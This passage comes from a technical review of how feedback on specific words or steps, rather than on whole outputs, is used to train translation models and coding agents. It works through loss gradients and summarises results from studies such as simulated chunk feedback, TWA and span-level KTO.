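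The situation is different when one mistake causes others. In the Hazara translation, "63 Prozent der Bevölkerung" translates the English correctly but no longer fits after "Er starb". The mistake is in the verb, so its credit should be its own score plus its effect on everything after it. A total score includes that effect, but a separate mark on each wrong word does not. An annotator who marks only "starb" places the blame correctly, while one who marks every word that no longer fits places some of it on words that were translated correctly.

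Scores that came before a token add only noise to its gradient. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, an appendix to an introductory course on reinforcement learning, proves this by splitting the gradient into one term for each pair of an action and a reward. Terms whose reward came before the action average zero, so training can drop them, but only if the scores are known separately. The first token's gradient then includes noise from all $T$ scores and the last token's from only its own, an average of $(T+1)/2$ scores per token, or 10.5 for 20 tokens.

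Omissions, such as the missing article before "Hazara", break the assumption that token scores add up to the output's score. Ratings can reflect omissions, which markings can't, but raters struggle with them. Kreutzer and colleagues found in their 2018 rating study that omissions were one source of disagreement on the five-point scale. The raters also had difficulty with long sentences with very few but essential errors. A missing "not" can ruin a translation in which every word is correct, and a low rating then penalises all the correct words.

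### A simulation with 2.3 million translations

Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov compared marks with sentence-level scores in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*. They simulated a user who highlights the correct part of a translation.

The researchers first trained a German-English and an English-Spanish model on general text. To adapt to a new domain, the German-English model then translated 800,000 sentences for a news task, and the English-Spanish model translated 1.5 million sentences from e-commerce. A program compared every translation with its reference and found the longest run of words they shared. Words in this run got a weight of 1 and all others 0. The models then trained on their own translations with these weights for another ten passes.

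For comparison, the researchers also gave each sentence a single weight, which was either its BLEU score or a value of 1 if more than a third of its words matched the reference and 0 otherwise.

| Training on the new domain | German-English BLEU | TER | English-Spanish BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 30.6 | 49.6 | 32.7 | 52.6 |
| Own translations, no feedback | 31.4 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 49.1 |
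| Sentence weight from BLEU | 31.4 | 48.1 | 36.0 | 48.4 |
| Sentence weight of 0 or 1 | 31.6 | 47.8 | 36.2 | 47.6 |
| Marks on any matching word | 32.2 | 47.0 | 37.9 | 45.4 |
| Marks on the longest matching run | 32.3 | 46.5 | 38.8 | 44.5 |
| References | about 34.3 | – | about 42.6 | – |

Training on the model's own translations without feedback raised BLEU by 0.8 and 2.9 points, nearly half of the improvement from marks. Sentence weights added at most another 0.2 and 0.6 points. Marks on the longest run scored 0.7 and 2.6 points higher than the best sentence weights.

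References improved on marks by a further 2.0 and 3.8 points. The paper estimates that marks recover 30% to 45% of the gain from adapting to the new domain, which is correct if the gain is measured from the models trained without feedback. Measured from the original baselines, the shares are 46% and 62%, but these include the improvement from self-training.

According to the researchers, marks help because many phrases translate the same way in different sentences. The German word "vorüber" ("over") is rare, and the model trained without feedback translated "Die Krise ist vorüber" as "The crisis is above all". That model had got the word right in three of the nine training sentences where it meant "over". Marks reinforced "is over" in those three, and the resulting model translated the test sentence correctly. When the researchers replaced all unmarked words with random ones, the results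 were only slightly worse, so a correct phrase seems to be useful even in a very bad sentence.

This does not directly test the variance calculation, because none of the sentence weights could be negative. When a sentence just passed the one-third rule, training reinforced all its words, including the nearly two thirds that didn't match. Markings prevented this, but they should help less when most words are right, which may be one reason sentence-level weights did nearly as well in the 2020 study.

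### Missed marks and wrong marks

Petrushkov and colleagues also added errors to the simulated marks on purpose. In one set of tests, the simulated user left some correct words unmarked. In another, the user made the same number of marks but put some of them on incorrect words.

| Marks | German-English BLEU | English-Spanish BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| 25% missing | 32.2 | 38.9 |
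| 50% missing | 31.9 | 38.1 |
| 75% missing | 31.4 | 36.7 |
| 10% wrong | 32.0 | 38.1 |
| 25% wrong | 31.5 | 37.2 |
| 50% wrong | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| 25% missing and 10% wrong | 31.6 | 38.1 |

Losing a quarter of the marks made almost no difference, but misplacing a quarter lowered scores by 0.8 and 1.6 points. When half of the marks were wrong, the Spanish model was no better than one trained without feedback, and the English one was worse.

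These results point to a problem with error marking: an error that the annotator overlooks becomes a wrong word with a positive weight, which is the more harmful kind of mistake. Suppose a quarter of the words are wrong and annotators mark half of these. About 14% of the unmarked words are then wrong, which is between the 10% and 25% levels tested. In the Spanish experiment, that would lower the score by roughly one BLEU point. Asking people to highlight good passages is safer, because training ignores any good word they skip, but they would have to highlight far more text.

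### Why simulated marks are harsher than human ones

In the English-Spanish data, the program marked only 40% of words as correct, while the annotators in the 2020 study left 87.5% unmarked. The models and languages differ, but much of this gap arises because the program, like BLEU and TER, counts correct wording as wrong if it isn't in the reference.

The problem is severe in the Hazara sentence, whose reference is "Er tötete 63% der Hazara-Bevölkerung". The longest run of whole words that the translation shares with it is a single word, either "Er" or "der". The program would therefore accept one word out of seven, whereas a person who marks only "starb" accepts six.

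This strictness does little damage when unmarked words have a weight of 0, because training only loses some good examples. With a weight of −0.5, training would lower the probability of "63 Prozent" and other correct phrases. Results from simulated marks are therefore weak evidence for how strongly to penalise words that people mark as wrong.

The simulated marks also share an advantage with the references in the 2020 study, because both teach the model the style of the references used to compute BLEU. Marks from a person who accepts every correct wording would teach it less of that style. So the simulation could overstate how much human marks would improve BLEU, even though it discards many good words.

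### Inferring the location from one score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still don't know how to reliably tell which tokens in a long output caused a single final reward. Several methods try to do this without asking people for marks.

One is to train a **value function**, a model that reads the text so far and predicts the final score. The credit for a token is then the change in the prediction:

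$$A_t = V(y_{\le t}) - V(y_{<t})$$

If the prediction is 0.7 after "Er" and 0.2 after "starb", the verb gets a credit of −0.5. Later words get about zero if they are no worse than expected after that verb. This handles early mistakes well, and the credits still add up to the final score minus the initial prediction. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method often used with human preferences, computes credit roughly this way.

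*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes accurate value functions for long texts as notoriously hard to train. VinePPO replaces the value function's learned prediction with an average score. It has the model finish the answer several times from a given point, then scores each result and takes the average. This did better than PPO on two sets of mathematics problems, but every extra estimate requires several new continuations and a score for each.

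A cheaper option is to divide the score that a reward model has already given. In the usual setup, which *RED* (2024) writes out, every token except the last gets a reward of zero from the reward model. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead give each token a share of the score:

$$r_t = \alpha_t R, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

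Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight that the reward model's last layer gives token $t$ when it computes the score. Chan and colleagues prove that a model optimal for the divided reward is also optimal for the original.

In one experiment, GPT-2 was trained to write positive film reviews. Dividing the reward among tokens by attention weights matched the best result of the ordinary method, which gives the whole reward at the end, in fewer than half the steps. In a dialogue task, the average reward during training was 6.55 with attention weights, 6.44 with an even division and 5.78 with the whole reward at the end. Most of that gain therefore didn't depend on knowing which tokens mattered. It probably came from spreading the reward out, which makes the value function easier to train. Location did matter for the film reviews, where the reward was 8.32 with attention weights, 7.21 with the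 whole reward at the end and 6.60 with an even division.

Chan and colleagues point out that attention weights are never negative, so all tokens in an output get a reward with the same sign. If the Hazara translation has a negative score, "63" can get a smaller penalty than "starb" but not a positive reward.

Segment rewards can have different signs. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits each answer into short phrases, starting a new one wherever the model was especially uncertain about the next token. The reward model scores each phrase, and the answer's score is the average. The reward model learns from ordinary preferences between whole answers, using the Bradley-Terry loss, so nobody has to judge individual phrases.

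The table shows results on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o compares a model's answers to 500 difficult questions with those of an older GPT-4. The figures are the model's win percentages.

| Unit that gets a reward | Phi-3-mini Instruct | Phi-3.1-mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.1 | 14.5 | 10.4 |
| Whole answer | 31.3 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| Token | 27.2 | 23.2 | 26.0 |
| Phrase | 34.0 | 28.5 | 30.4 |

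Rewards for phrases worked best in all three cases. Rewards for single tokens helped two of the models, but for Phi-3-mini Instruct they did worse than a single reward. One reason may be that a token is often only part of a word. Yin and colleagues show a token-level reward model giving high rewards to a few letters within a word.

The advantage of phrases, however, depended on correcting for how typical rewards vary with position in the answer. With three other ways of scaling the rewards, Phi-3-mini Instruct scored between 29.2 and 31.3, no better than with one reward for the whole answer.

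Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that dividing credit very finely can make training unstable when the credit comes from one noisy score. Their method first replaces each sentence with variants and divides the reward among the sentences by how much it changes. It then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, within limits. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, a model trained this way won 53% and lost 36.5% against one trained on undivided rewards. Its margin was narrower, 48% to 43%, against a method based on Shapley values, which average a segment's contribution over many combinations of segments.

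Training with token-level credit alone was less stable, especially at high learning rates. But the full method's final answers beat those from token-level credit by only 7 points, compared with 19 points for sentence-level credit. Token-level credit thus seems to matter for answer quality, even if sentence-level credit makes training more stable.

Credit assignment is easier when we know which tokens a score depends on. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, published in October 2026, studies training with several automatic rewards at once. In tool use, for example, one reward depends only on whether the model wrote the formatting tags correctly. The paper compares adding up all the rewards for every token with giving each reward only to the tokens it concerns. Targeted rewards gave the best average results on all three tasks and with all six models. Because both methods use the same underlying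 scores, this is unusually clean evidence that location itself helps. Human marks also link a judgement to the words it concerns, though with more mistakes.

### When one score per answer is enough

A program can check the answer to many mathematics and coding problems, so scoring another attempt takes only computing time. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for these problems, has the model attempt each one several times. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and assigns the result to every token in that attempt. According to Zhang, this works reasonably well in mathematics even though solutions run from about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens.

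Only tokens that affect the score add noise to the total, so variance at such lengths is less of a problem than the calculation seems to imply. If 20 choices decide whether a 10,000-token solution succeeds, the factor for each of those choices is about 20. The other tokens get random updates that cancel out over many attempts.

A single score for a whole attempt works less well for agents, which use tools over many turns. In one software engineering setup that Zhang cites, an attempt averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A wrong tool call in the third turn got the same penalty as dozens of sensible actions after it. Even in mathematics, scoring individual steps can save computing time. Zhang reports that one method, which measures how much worse a solution gets when a step is missing, trained 3.4 times as efficiently as GRPO.

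Theory also shows that a single score needn't be as wasteful as the simple gradient makes it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, estimate the reward $r$ of each step by regression on totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_{i=1}^n \left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^{(i)}, a_h^{(i)}) - R_i\right)^2$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, and the action $a_h$ taken in situation $s_h$ earns a reward. If "starb" appears in many rated translations, a model can learn from their scores what the word contributes. Jia and colleagues prove that learning from totals needs at most a polynomial factor more data than learning from step scores, provided the data cover the steps that the trained model will take.

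A polynomial factor can still be large. Their bound on the error grows with $H^{3/2}/\sqrt{n}$ for $H$ steps and $n$ examples, so twice as many steps could require eight times as many examples to guarantee the same accuracy. The factor of $T$ from the variance calculation is also polynomial. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives the factor by which labels on each step reduce the number of examples needed to find the wrong step. It is about $H/\ln H$ for a chain of $H$ steps, or 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

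The type of score also matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) compares numerical totals with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down when a person judges a task in $m$ equal segments. With numerical totals, more segments barely help. They provide more observations, but each covers less of the task, and the two effects cancel out if only overall performance matters.

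With thumbs, the learner's losses contain a factor of $e^{H r_{\max}/2m}$, where $H$ is the number of steps, $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step, and $m$ is the number of segments that each get a thumb. For 100 steps and a maximum reward of 0.5, this factor is 72 billion with one thumb for the whole task and 3.5 with 20 segments. The factor is so large with one thumb because a long and mostly good performance nearly always gets a thumbs-up, which gives little information about small improvements. This is a worst case, and in practice people would probably judge a long answer against other long answers, which keeps their thumbs informative. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, found the same contrast for tasks with very many possible situations, and in their analysis equal segments did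 at least as well as cleverly chosen ones.

All of these methods that work without error locations need many scored outputs, which people produce slowly. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calls labels on every step the gold standard, but expensive, because an expert or a formal checker must examine each step. But an annotator who rates a long answer has to read it anyway, and in the earlier five-minute example, marking the errors added only about 7% to the time. For 1,000 such answers, that is less than 6 hours. If the marks only halve the number of answers needed for training, from 2,000 to 1,000, they save the 83 hours that the other 1,000 would take.

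## Training directly on marked text

A developer who has a set of marked outputs can fine-tune a model on them without first training a reward model. The developer usually trains on the unmarked words with ordinary maximum likelihood. The developer can ignore the marked words, give them a negative weight, or apply the unlikelihood loss, a penalty that shrinks as a word becomes less probable.

### How hard each method pushes

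Before choosing a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns these scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The gradient with respect to a marked token's logit shows how strongly a training step pushes that token's probability down, and a weight of 0 gives no push.

With a weight of −1 in the weighted likelihood, training minimises $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the marked token. The push of this negative likelihood is

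$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

The unlikelihood loss, from *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck and colleagues, 2020), is $-\log(1-p)$. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, derive its push:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\left[-\log(1-p)\right] = \frac{1}{1-p}\cdot p(1-p) = p$$

| Probability of the marked token | Ignoring it | Negative likelihood | Unlikelihood |
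|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

When an error has a probability of 0.9, the model makes it nearly every time. Negative likelihood hardly pushes against the error at that point, while unlikelihood pushes at almost full strength. At 0.001, the model has practically stopped making the error, but negative likelihood now pushes against it at almost full strength and unlikelihood hardly pushes at all.

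### Why a negative weight can damage a model

The logarithm has no lower limit, so lowering the probability of a word marked as wrong always reduces the negative likelihood loss further. Lowering the probability of "starb" from 1 to 0.001 fixes the translation and reduces the loss by 6.9. Lowering it again to 0.000001 reduces the loss by the same amount but makes no visible difference to the translation. Because the model uses the same parameters for all sentences, these further reductions can disrupt its output for sentences in which "starb" is correct.

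The weight of −0.5 in the 2020 study halves the push but doesn't make it fade. The push may have done no harm there because the dataset was small and annotators marked only one word in eight.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *RIFT* that negative weights cause training to collapse. They describe the gradient as exploding, since the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/p$. The softmax cancels this factor, because $p$ responds less to its logit as $p$ shrinks, and the gradient with respect to the logit never exceeds 1 in size. The danger therefore comes more from many moderate updates in the same direction than from a single enormous one.

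Reinforcement learning limits this danger, because the model has to generate a token before training can penalise it. A token with a probability of 0.001 comes up once in 1,000 attempts, so the average push against it is only $0.001 \times 0.999$. In a fixed set of marked translations, the same word appears in every pass through the data, however improbable it has become.

Penalties on improbable tokens may help keep reinforcement learning stable. According to *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026), they lower the entropy of the model's predictions, concentrating probability on fewer tokens. Restricting these penalties raised entropy and caused training to collapse. This result does not carry over to training on fixed data, where the model is penalized for errors far more often than it makes them.

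Liu and colleagues replace $\log p$ with $p$ for bad outputs. The push against a bad output is then $p(1-p)$, which equals the average push in reinforcement learning and becomes small when $p$ is low. They labelled whole answers to mathematics problems as right or wrong, and their method scored 2 to 11 percentage points higher than training on the right answers alone.

The penalty may not have contributed much. Taken literally, the formula uses the probability of the entire answer. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is less than one in a billion, and the penalty barely changes the model. Changing the penalty's weight from −0.2 to −0.8 changed the average score by less than a point. The two methods also used different learning rates, which could explain part of the gain.

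### The weakness of unlikelihood

Mu and colleagues see a different danger in unlikelihood. When it pushes the marked token down, every other token $j$ goes up by

$$p_j \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At $p = 0.99$ the fraction is 99, which the paper calls an explosion, but it multiplies probabilities that total only 0.01. The upward pushes therefore add up to 0.99, the same as the downward push. The loss does become infinite if a program rounds $p$ to exactly 1, but this numerical problem has simple fixes.

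The more serious problem is that unlikelihood pushes down hardest on the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability, and many of these are harmless. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) gives punctuation and spaces as examples. If a marked phrase contains a comma with a probability of 0.99 and a wrong word with a probability of 0.3, unlikelihood pushes down on the comma more than three times as hard as on the word. The model could unlearn some punctuation before it unlearns the error.

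Applying the loss to a whole wrong answer makes this worse. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to mathematics problems, then added a token-level unlikelihood loss on 50,000 wrong solutions that the model had considered likely. They gave this penalty a tiny weight, suggesting values such as 0.0001. With the penalty, the share of problems solved on a single attempt fell from 26.2% to 25.6% for the smaller of their two main models and from 38.8% to 37.0% for the larger. The penalty was meant to make the models explore more varied solutions, not to raise this score directly. Still, most steps in a wrong solution may be fine, and the loss penalizes all of them.

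### Penalising a span as a unit

Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, designed a loss that does not push equally against every token in a marked phrase. Their method, Training with Annotations (TWA), fine-tunes translation models on MQM error spans. It handles a marked translation as follows:

1. Unmarked text before the first error gets ordinary maximum likelihood training.
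2. Each marked span gets an unlikelihood loss on the span's total probability.
3. Unmarked text after the first error gets no training.

The loss on a marked span is

$$L_{\text{span}} = -|w|\log(1 - p_{\text{span}}), \qquad p_{\text{span}} = \prod_{t \in \text{span}} p_t$$

The weight $|w|$ is the error's usual MQM score (5, 1 or 0.1). The usual MQM score for a passage that isn't a translation at all is 25, but Zhang and colleagues use 5 here too.

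Their example is the phrase "a blessing in disguise", where the correct translation would be "a blessing in adversity". The model writes "disguise" as two tokens, "dis" and "guise". The mistake is the first token, since almost nothing but "guise" can follow "a blessing in dis". Training the model not to write "guise" in this position would make its spelling worse without improving its translation.

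Suppose the model gives "dis" a probability of 0.2 and "guise" a probability of 0.95, so the span has a probability of 0.19. With a weight of 1, the push on each token is

$$\frac{p_{\text{span}}}{1 - p_{\text{span}}}\,(1 - p_t)$$

The fraction is $0.19/0.81 \approx 0.235$. The loss therefore applies a penalty of $0.235 \times 0.8 \approx 0.19$ to "dis" and $0.235 \times 0.05 \approx 0.01$ to "guise". Token-level unlikelihood would apply 0.2 to "dis" and 0.95 to "guise", which puts most of the penalty on the wrong token.

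The span loss always pushes hardest on the token to which the model gave the lowest probability. That token is often the actual error, but not when the model gives the wrong token a high probability. Suppose an annotator marks "starb 63" in the Hazara sentence, and the model gives "starb" a probability of 0.9 and "63" a probability of 0.5 because the number could also be written as a word. The span loss then pushes 0.41 on the correct number and only 0.08 on the wrong verb. Annotators would avoid this by marking only the wrong words.

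Long spans get very little push because the product of many probabilities is small. If a span has ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, its total probability is 0.11 and each token gets a push of 0.02, compared with 0.8 under token-level unlikelihood. The small push protects the harmless words in a long span, but it also means marking an entire bad sentence has almost no effect.

Zhang and colleagues compared the rank of each token in four training examples before and after fine-tuning. The part of the marked span that dropped in rank varied between examples, sometimes one token and sometimes several. The researchers take this as a sign that the model learns what to penalise, though four examples are too few to show how often it picks the right token.

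### Results on marked translations

The training data came from the 2020 and 2021 editions of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Professional translators had marked about 28,000 English-German and 31,000 Chinese-English translations, roughly ten for each source text. About 11% of the tokens in the German translations and 14% in the English ones were inside an error span.

The researchers compared TWA with four baselines:

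- **Ordinary fine-tuning** trains on every translation and disregards the marks.
- **Filtering** trains only on human references and translations without any marks.
- **Sequence-level unlikelihood** penalises a whole translation if it contains any error.
- **DPO** trains on pairs of translations of the same text, ordered by their total MQM scores.

The neural metrics MetricX (lower is better) and COMET (higher is better) scored the results on the 2023 test sets.

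| Training | English-German MetricX | COMET | Chinese-English MetricX | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.203 | 0.429 | 4.938 | 0.066 |
| *Machine translations only* | | | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.573 | 0.481 | 4.253 | 0.255 |
| DPO | 3.792 | 0.455 | 4.072 | 0.113 |
| TWA | 2.944 | 0.507 | 4.091 | 0.277 |
| *With human references added* | | | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.159 | 0.491 | 4.094 | 0.271 |
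| DPO | 3.564 | 0.442 | 4.063 | 0.113 |
| Filtering | 2.950 | 0.499 | 4.004 | 0.289 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 3.158 | 0.485 | 3.993 | 0.284 |
| TWA | 2.882 | 0.513 | 3.965 | 0.290 |

TWA was significantly better than every baseline for English-German and was in the top group in every comparison. DPO and sequence-level unlikelihood also used the annotations, but only to judge whole translations, and they were not reliably better than ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying which words were at fault.

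Filtering came much closer to TWA, achieving 95% of its improvement over the base model in English-German MetricX and 83% in COMET. For Chinese-English the two methods were nearly equal. Filtering needs only a yes-or-no judgement of each translation, so most of the benefit did not depend on knowing where the errors were. Marks were more valuable without references, at least for English-German, where TWA on machine translations alone did as well as filtering with references included.

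The experiment was limited by its model, which had 602 million parameters and was small by current standards. The model's own translations were worse on average than those in the training data, so it could improve just by imitating that data. A stronger model would have less to gain that way.

Zhang and colleagues also used only automatic metrics, both to measure results and to choose which version of each model to test. MetricX was trained on the WMT annotations from 2020 and 2021, the same ones used for fine-tuning, so it may favour methods that reproduce the annotators' habits. COMET was not trained on those annotations, and it also ranks TWA first in both language pairs, although the lead over filtering for Chinese-English is only 0.001. However, MetricX rates DPO on Chinese-English machine translations slightly above TWA, while COMET rates it far below ordinary fine-tuning.

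### Which part of the method helps

Zhang and colleagues added the parts of TWA one at a time, using machine translations only.

| Training | English-German MetricX | COMET | Chinese-English MetricX | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All text, including errors | 3.573 | 0.481 | 4.253 | 0.255 |
| Errors ignored | 3.488 | 0.487 | 4.120 | 0.283 |
| Errors penalised with span unlikelihood | 3.325 | 0.495 | 4.088 | 0.284 |
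| Text after the first error also ignored | 2.944 | 0.507 | 4.091 | 0.277 |

Penalising errors improved MetricX scores by 0.16 for English-German and by 0.03 for Chinese-English, compared with ignoring them. The gain may be small partly because the translations came from other systems, and the unlikelihood penalty had little effect on errors this model was already unlikely to make. Marks on the model's own output might be more useful, because they would cover errors it does make.

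The choice of penalty made a larger difference. In a separate test, the researchers replaced span unlikelihood with negative likelihood, and MetricX worsened from 2.944 to 3.477 for English-German and from 4.091 to 4.730 for Chinese-English. The Chinese-English model's COMET score fell from 0.277 to 0.108, far below that of a model that ignored the marks and trained on all the text, including the errors.

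### What to do with text after an error

In the Hazara sentence, TWA trains the model to write "Er", penalises "starb", and ignores the other five words. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to avoid "starb" will never need to continue from it, so the later words are irrelevant at best. TWA still penalises any later marked errors, but an early mistake leaves most of a translation's correct text unused in training.

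For English-German, this rule accounted for about 60% of TWA's MetricX gain over ordinary fine-tuning. For Chinese-English, it made no difference to MetricX and significantly lowered COMET. Zhang and colleagues don't identify the reason. The rule also acts as a mild filter, because a translation with an early error contributes little to training and a flawless one contributes fully. Filtering out faulty translations also helped more for English-German than for Chinese-English, so this filtering effect may partly explain the difference. A developer with a new dataset would have to try training both with and without the rule.

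With coding agents, the later text is clearly worth keeping, because an agent whose command fails sees an error message and usually tries something else. *SWE-Mirror* (2025) trained models on successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, and compared three ways to handle the failed turns in them: training on everything, deleting the failed turns, and keeping them in the context with a weight of 0.

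Keeping the failed turns but not training on them worked best for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and at every dataset size, and the advantage grew with more data. Training on 4,096 attempts this way raised the larger model's success rate from 6.2% to 35.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Deleting a failed turn removes the error message that the next action responds to, so the model can't learn how to recover.

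A translation model gets no such message. It writes "63 Prozent" after "Er starb" without correcting itself, so there is no recovery to learn from. An agent will also still make some mistakes after training, so it will need to learn how to respond to them.

*SWE-Lego* (2026) reports a gain of over 2 points from the same technique. A program finds the failed turns by searching for error messages, but ignores errors that are expected because the agent is running tests or deliberately reproducing a bug. *Let It Flow* (2025) likewise gives a weight of 0 to turns that cause a tool error. Such marks take almost no effort to produce, but they miss mistakes that don't trigger an error message, such as a command that runs normally but edits the wrong file.

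### Learning from rejected replies

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, uses human feedback to mark parts of a coding agent's work. The feedback comes from conversations between the company's senior software engineers and a coding assistant. An engineer who writes "no, revert it" has in effect marked the previous reply as bad, and one who writes "do it" has approved a plan. A language model read the engineers' messages and labelled each reply positive, neutral or negative.

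The dataset contains about 126,000 conversations and 536,000 rounds. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. When an assistant has done its job, people usually move on to the next request without praising it.

A "span" here is everything the agent did in response to one request, which may include many commands and edits. Each mark therefore covers much more than a mark on a translated phrase, but less than a single rating for the whole conversation.

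The Qwen team first tried reweighted fine-tuning, giving positive replies a weight of 1.2, neutral ones a weight of 1, and negative ones various weights. The scores are averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| Weight on negative replies | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 41.8% |

Ignoring the negative replies made the model worse, whereas ignoring errors helped in both TWA and *SWE-Mirror*. The size of the marked unit probably explains the difference. A failed command is nearly all error, but a reply that an engineer rejects may contain dozens of sensible actions and one bad decision, and a weight of 0 discards the sensible actions along with the bad decision. The scores don't change smoothly with the weight, so part of the gain at 0.8 could be luck.

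The team's second method, span-level KTO, applies the KTO loss to each reply separately and can push the model away from bad replies. The reward $r(S)$ of a span $S$ is the change in its log-probability since training began, and the reference point $z$ is a running average of the rewards of all spans. A coefficient $\lambda_l$ scales the loss on negative replies.

Neutral replies get ordinary maximum likelihood training, so the model still learns from most of the text. Within a negative reply, the push on each token is

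$$\lambda_l\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\left(1-\sigma(u)\right)(1 - p_t), \qquad u = \beta(z - r(S))$$

This loss is negative likelihood multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the whole span becomes less probable than it was before this training. It therefore depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, whereas unlikelihood depends only on the error's current probability.

The best value of $\beta$ was 0.01, which suits long replies but would not suit short marks. The factor $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ almost vanishes when $u$ reaches 5, which requires a change of 500 in the span's log-probability. Over 1,000 tokens, the average token would lose about 40% of its probability. Over a marked phrase of three tokens, each token's probability would have to shrink by a factor of about $10^{72}$. The factor would therefore practically never vanish, and the loss would behave like negative likelihood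 with a small weight. Span-level KTO on marked phrases would need a much larger $\beta$.

Span-level KTO gave the best results on all five benchmarks. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised the share of solved tasks from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal benchmark. Reweighting gained only 1 point on SWE-bench Verified. On OctoBench, which tests whether agents follow instructions, the scores were 62.3% for ordinary fine-tuning, 67.0% for reweighting and 67.4% for KTO, so reweighting achieved nearly all of KTO's gain.

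On tasks the model failed to solve, an automated judge also rated its efficiency 34.5% higher and its communication 26.5% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning.

Negative replies outnumbered positive ones by almost six to one. KTO usually corrects such an imbalance with unequal weights, but here the highest weight tested for negative replies, 1.0, did better than 0.6 or 0.3. The main results don't include KTO with one label per conversation, so they show that training against negative replies helps, but not how much of the gain came from labelling each reply separately.

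### Marking single functions

In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined a KTO loss on a whole program with a KTO loss on each of its functions. They used automatically generated tests to determine which functions were correct.

The tests located faults well. When the researchers replaced the functions marked as faulty with correct versions, 74.9% of the failing programs worked. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions marked as correct repaired 1.2%.

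The gains from function labels were small. On BigCodeBench Hard, a model with 3 billion parameters solved 11.5% of the tasks after ordinary KTO and 12.8% with function labels, a difference of about two of the 148 tasks. On LiveCodeBench the score rose from 11.6% to 12.7%, while results on easier benchmarks hardly changed. The advantage on the two hard benchmarks appeared in all three repeated runs, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

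Most of the benefit came from cases where the two kinds of label conflicted. For example, a program might pass its tests despite containing a faulty function, and a label for the whole program would reward that function along with the rest. Without these cases, the score on BigCodeBench Hard fell to that of ordinary KTO.

### Rewriting the marked span

All of these losses can push a model away from an error without showing it what to write instead. CH-Wang and colleagues use a language model to rewrite the spans that annotators disliked, guided by the annotators' reasons. It rewrites one span at a time, from left to right, so each version of the answer differs from the previous one in a single place. Each pair of neighbouring versions becomes a preference pair for direct alignment training, with the newer version preferred.

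Because the two versions share most of their text, the training signal comes mainly from the rewritten passage. This method did better than both training on ordinary preferences between two answers and rewriting the whole answer at once. It also avoids the choice between negative likelihood and unlikelihood, but if a rewrite is worse than the span it replaces, the model learns the wrong preference from that pair.

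## Turning marks into rewards

A loss computed directly on marked text can use only the outputs that people have marked. A developer can instead train a reward model on a few thousand marked outputs and use it to mark new ones. During reinforcement learning, the reward model provides a reward after each sentence or step, for as many outputs as the developer can generate.

### One reward model for each kind of error

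Wu and colleagues built such a system in 2023 and called it Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Its reward models learned from about 2,800 answers that crowd workers had checked against Wikipedia passages. Since the workers rarely agreed on exact boundaries, the researchers tied each type of error to a larger unit:

- **Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence** applies to a clause, which ends at a comma or semicolon.
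- **Incorrect or unverifiable facts** apply to a sentence.
- **Missing information** applies to the whole answer.

Each error type has its own reward model, based on Longformer, a small language model. The first reads the question and the answer, with a separator before every clause, and classifies each clause at its separator. In training, a clause counts as faulty if any part of it overlaps a marked span. The second does the same for sentences and also reads the passages. Workers didn't check the facts in text they had marked as irrelevant, so training skips sentences that carry only that mark. Both models return +1 for a clean clause or sentence and −1 for a faulty one. The third is trained with the same loss as a preference reward model, on pairs of answers in which one leaves out more than the other.

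Each verdict becomes a reward on the last token of the unit it concerns:

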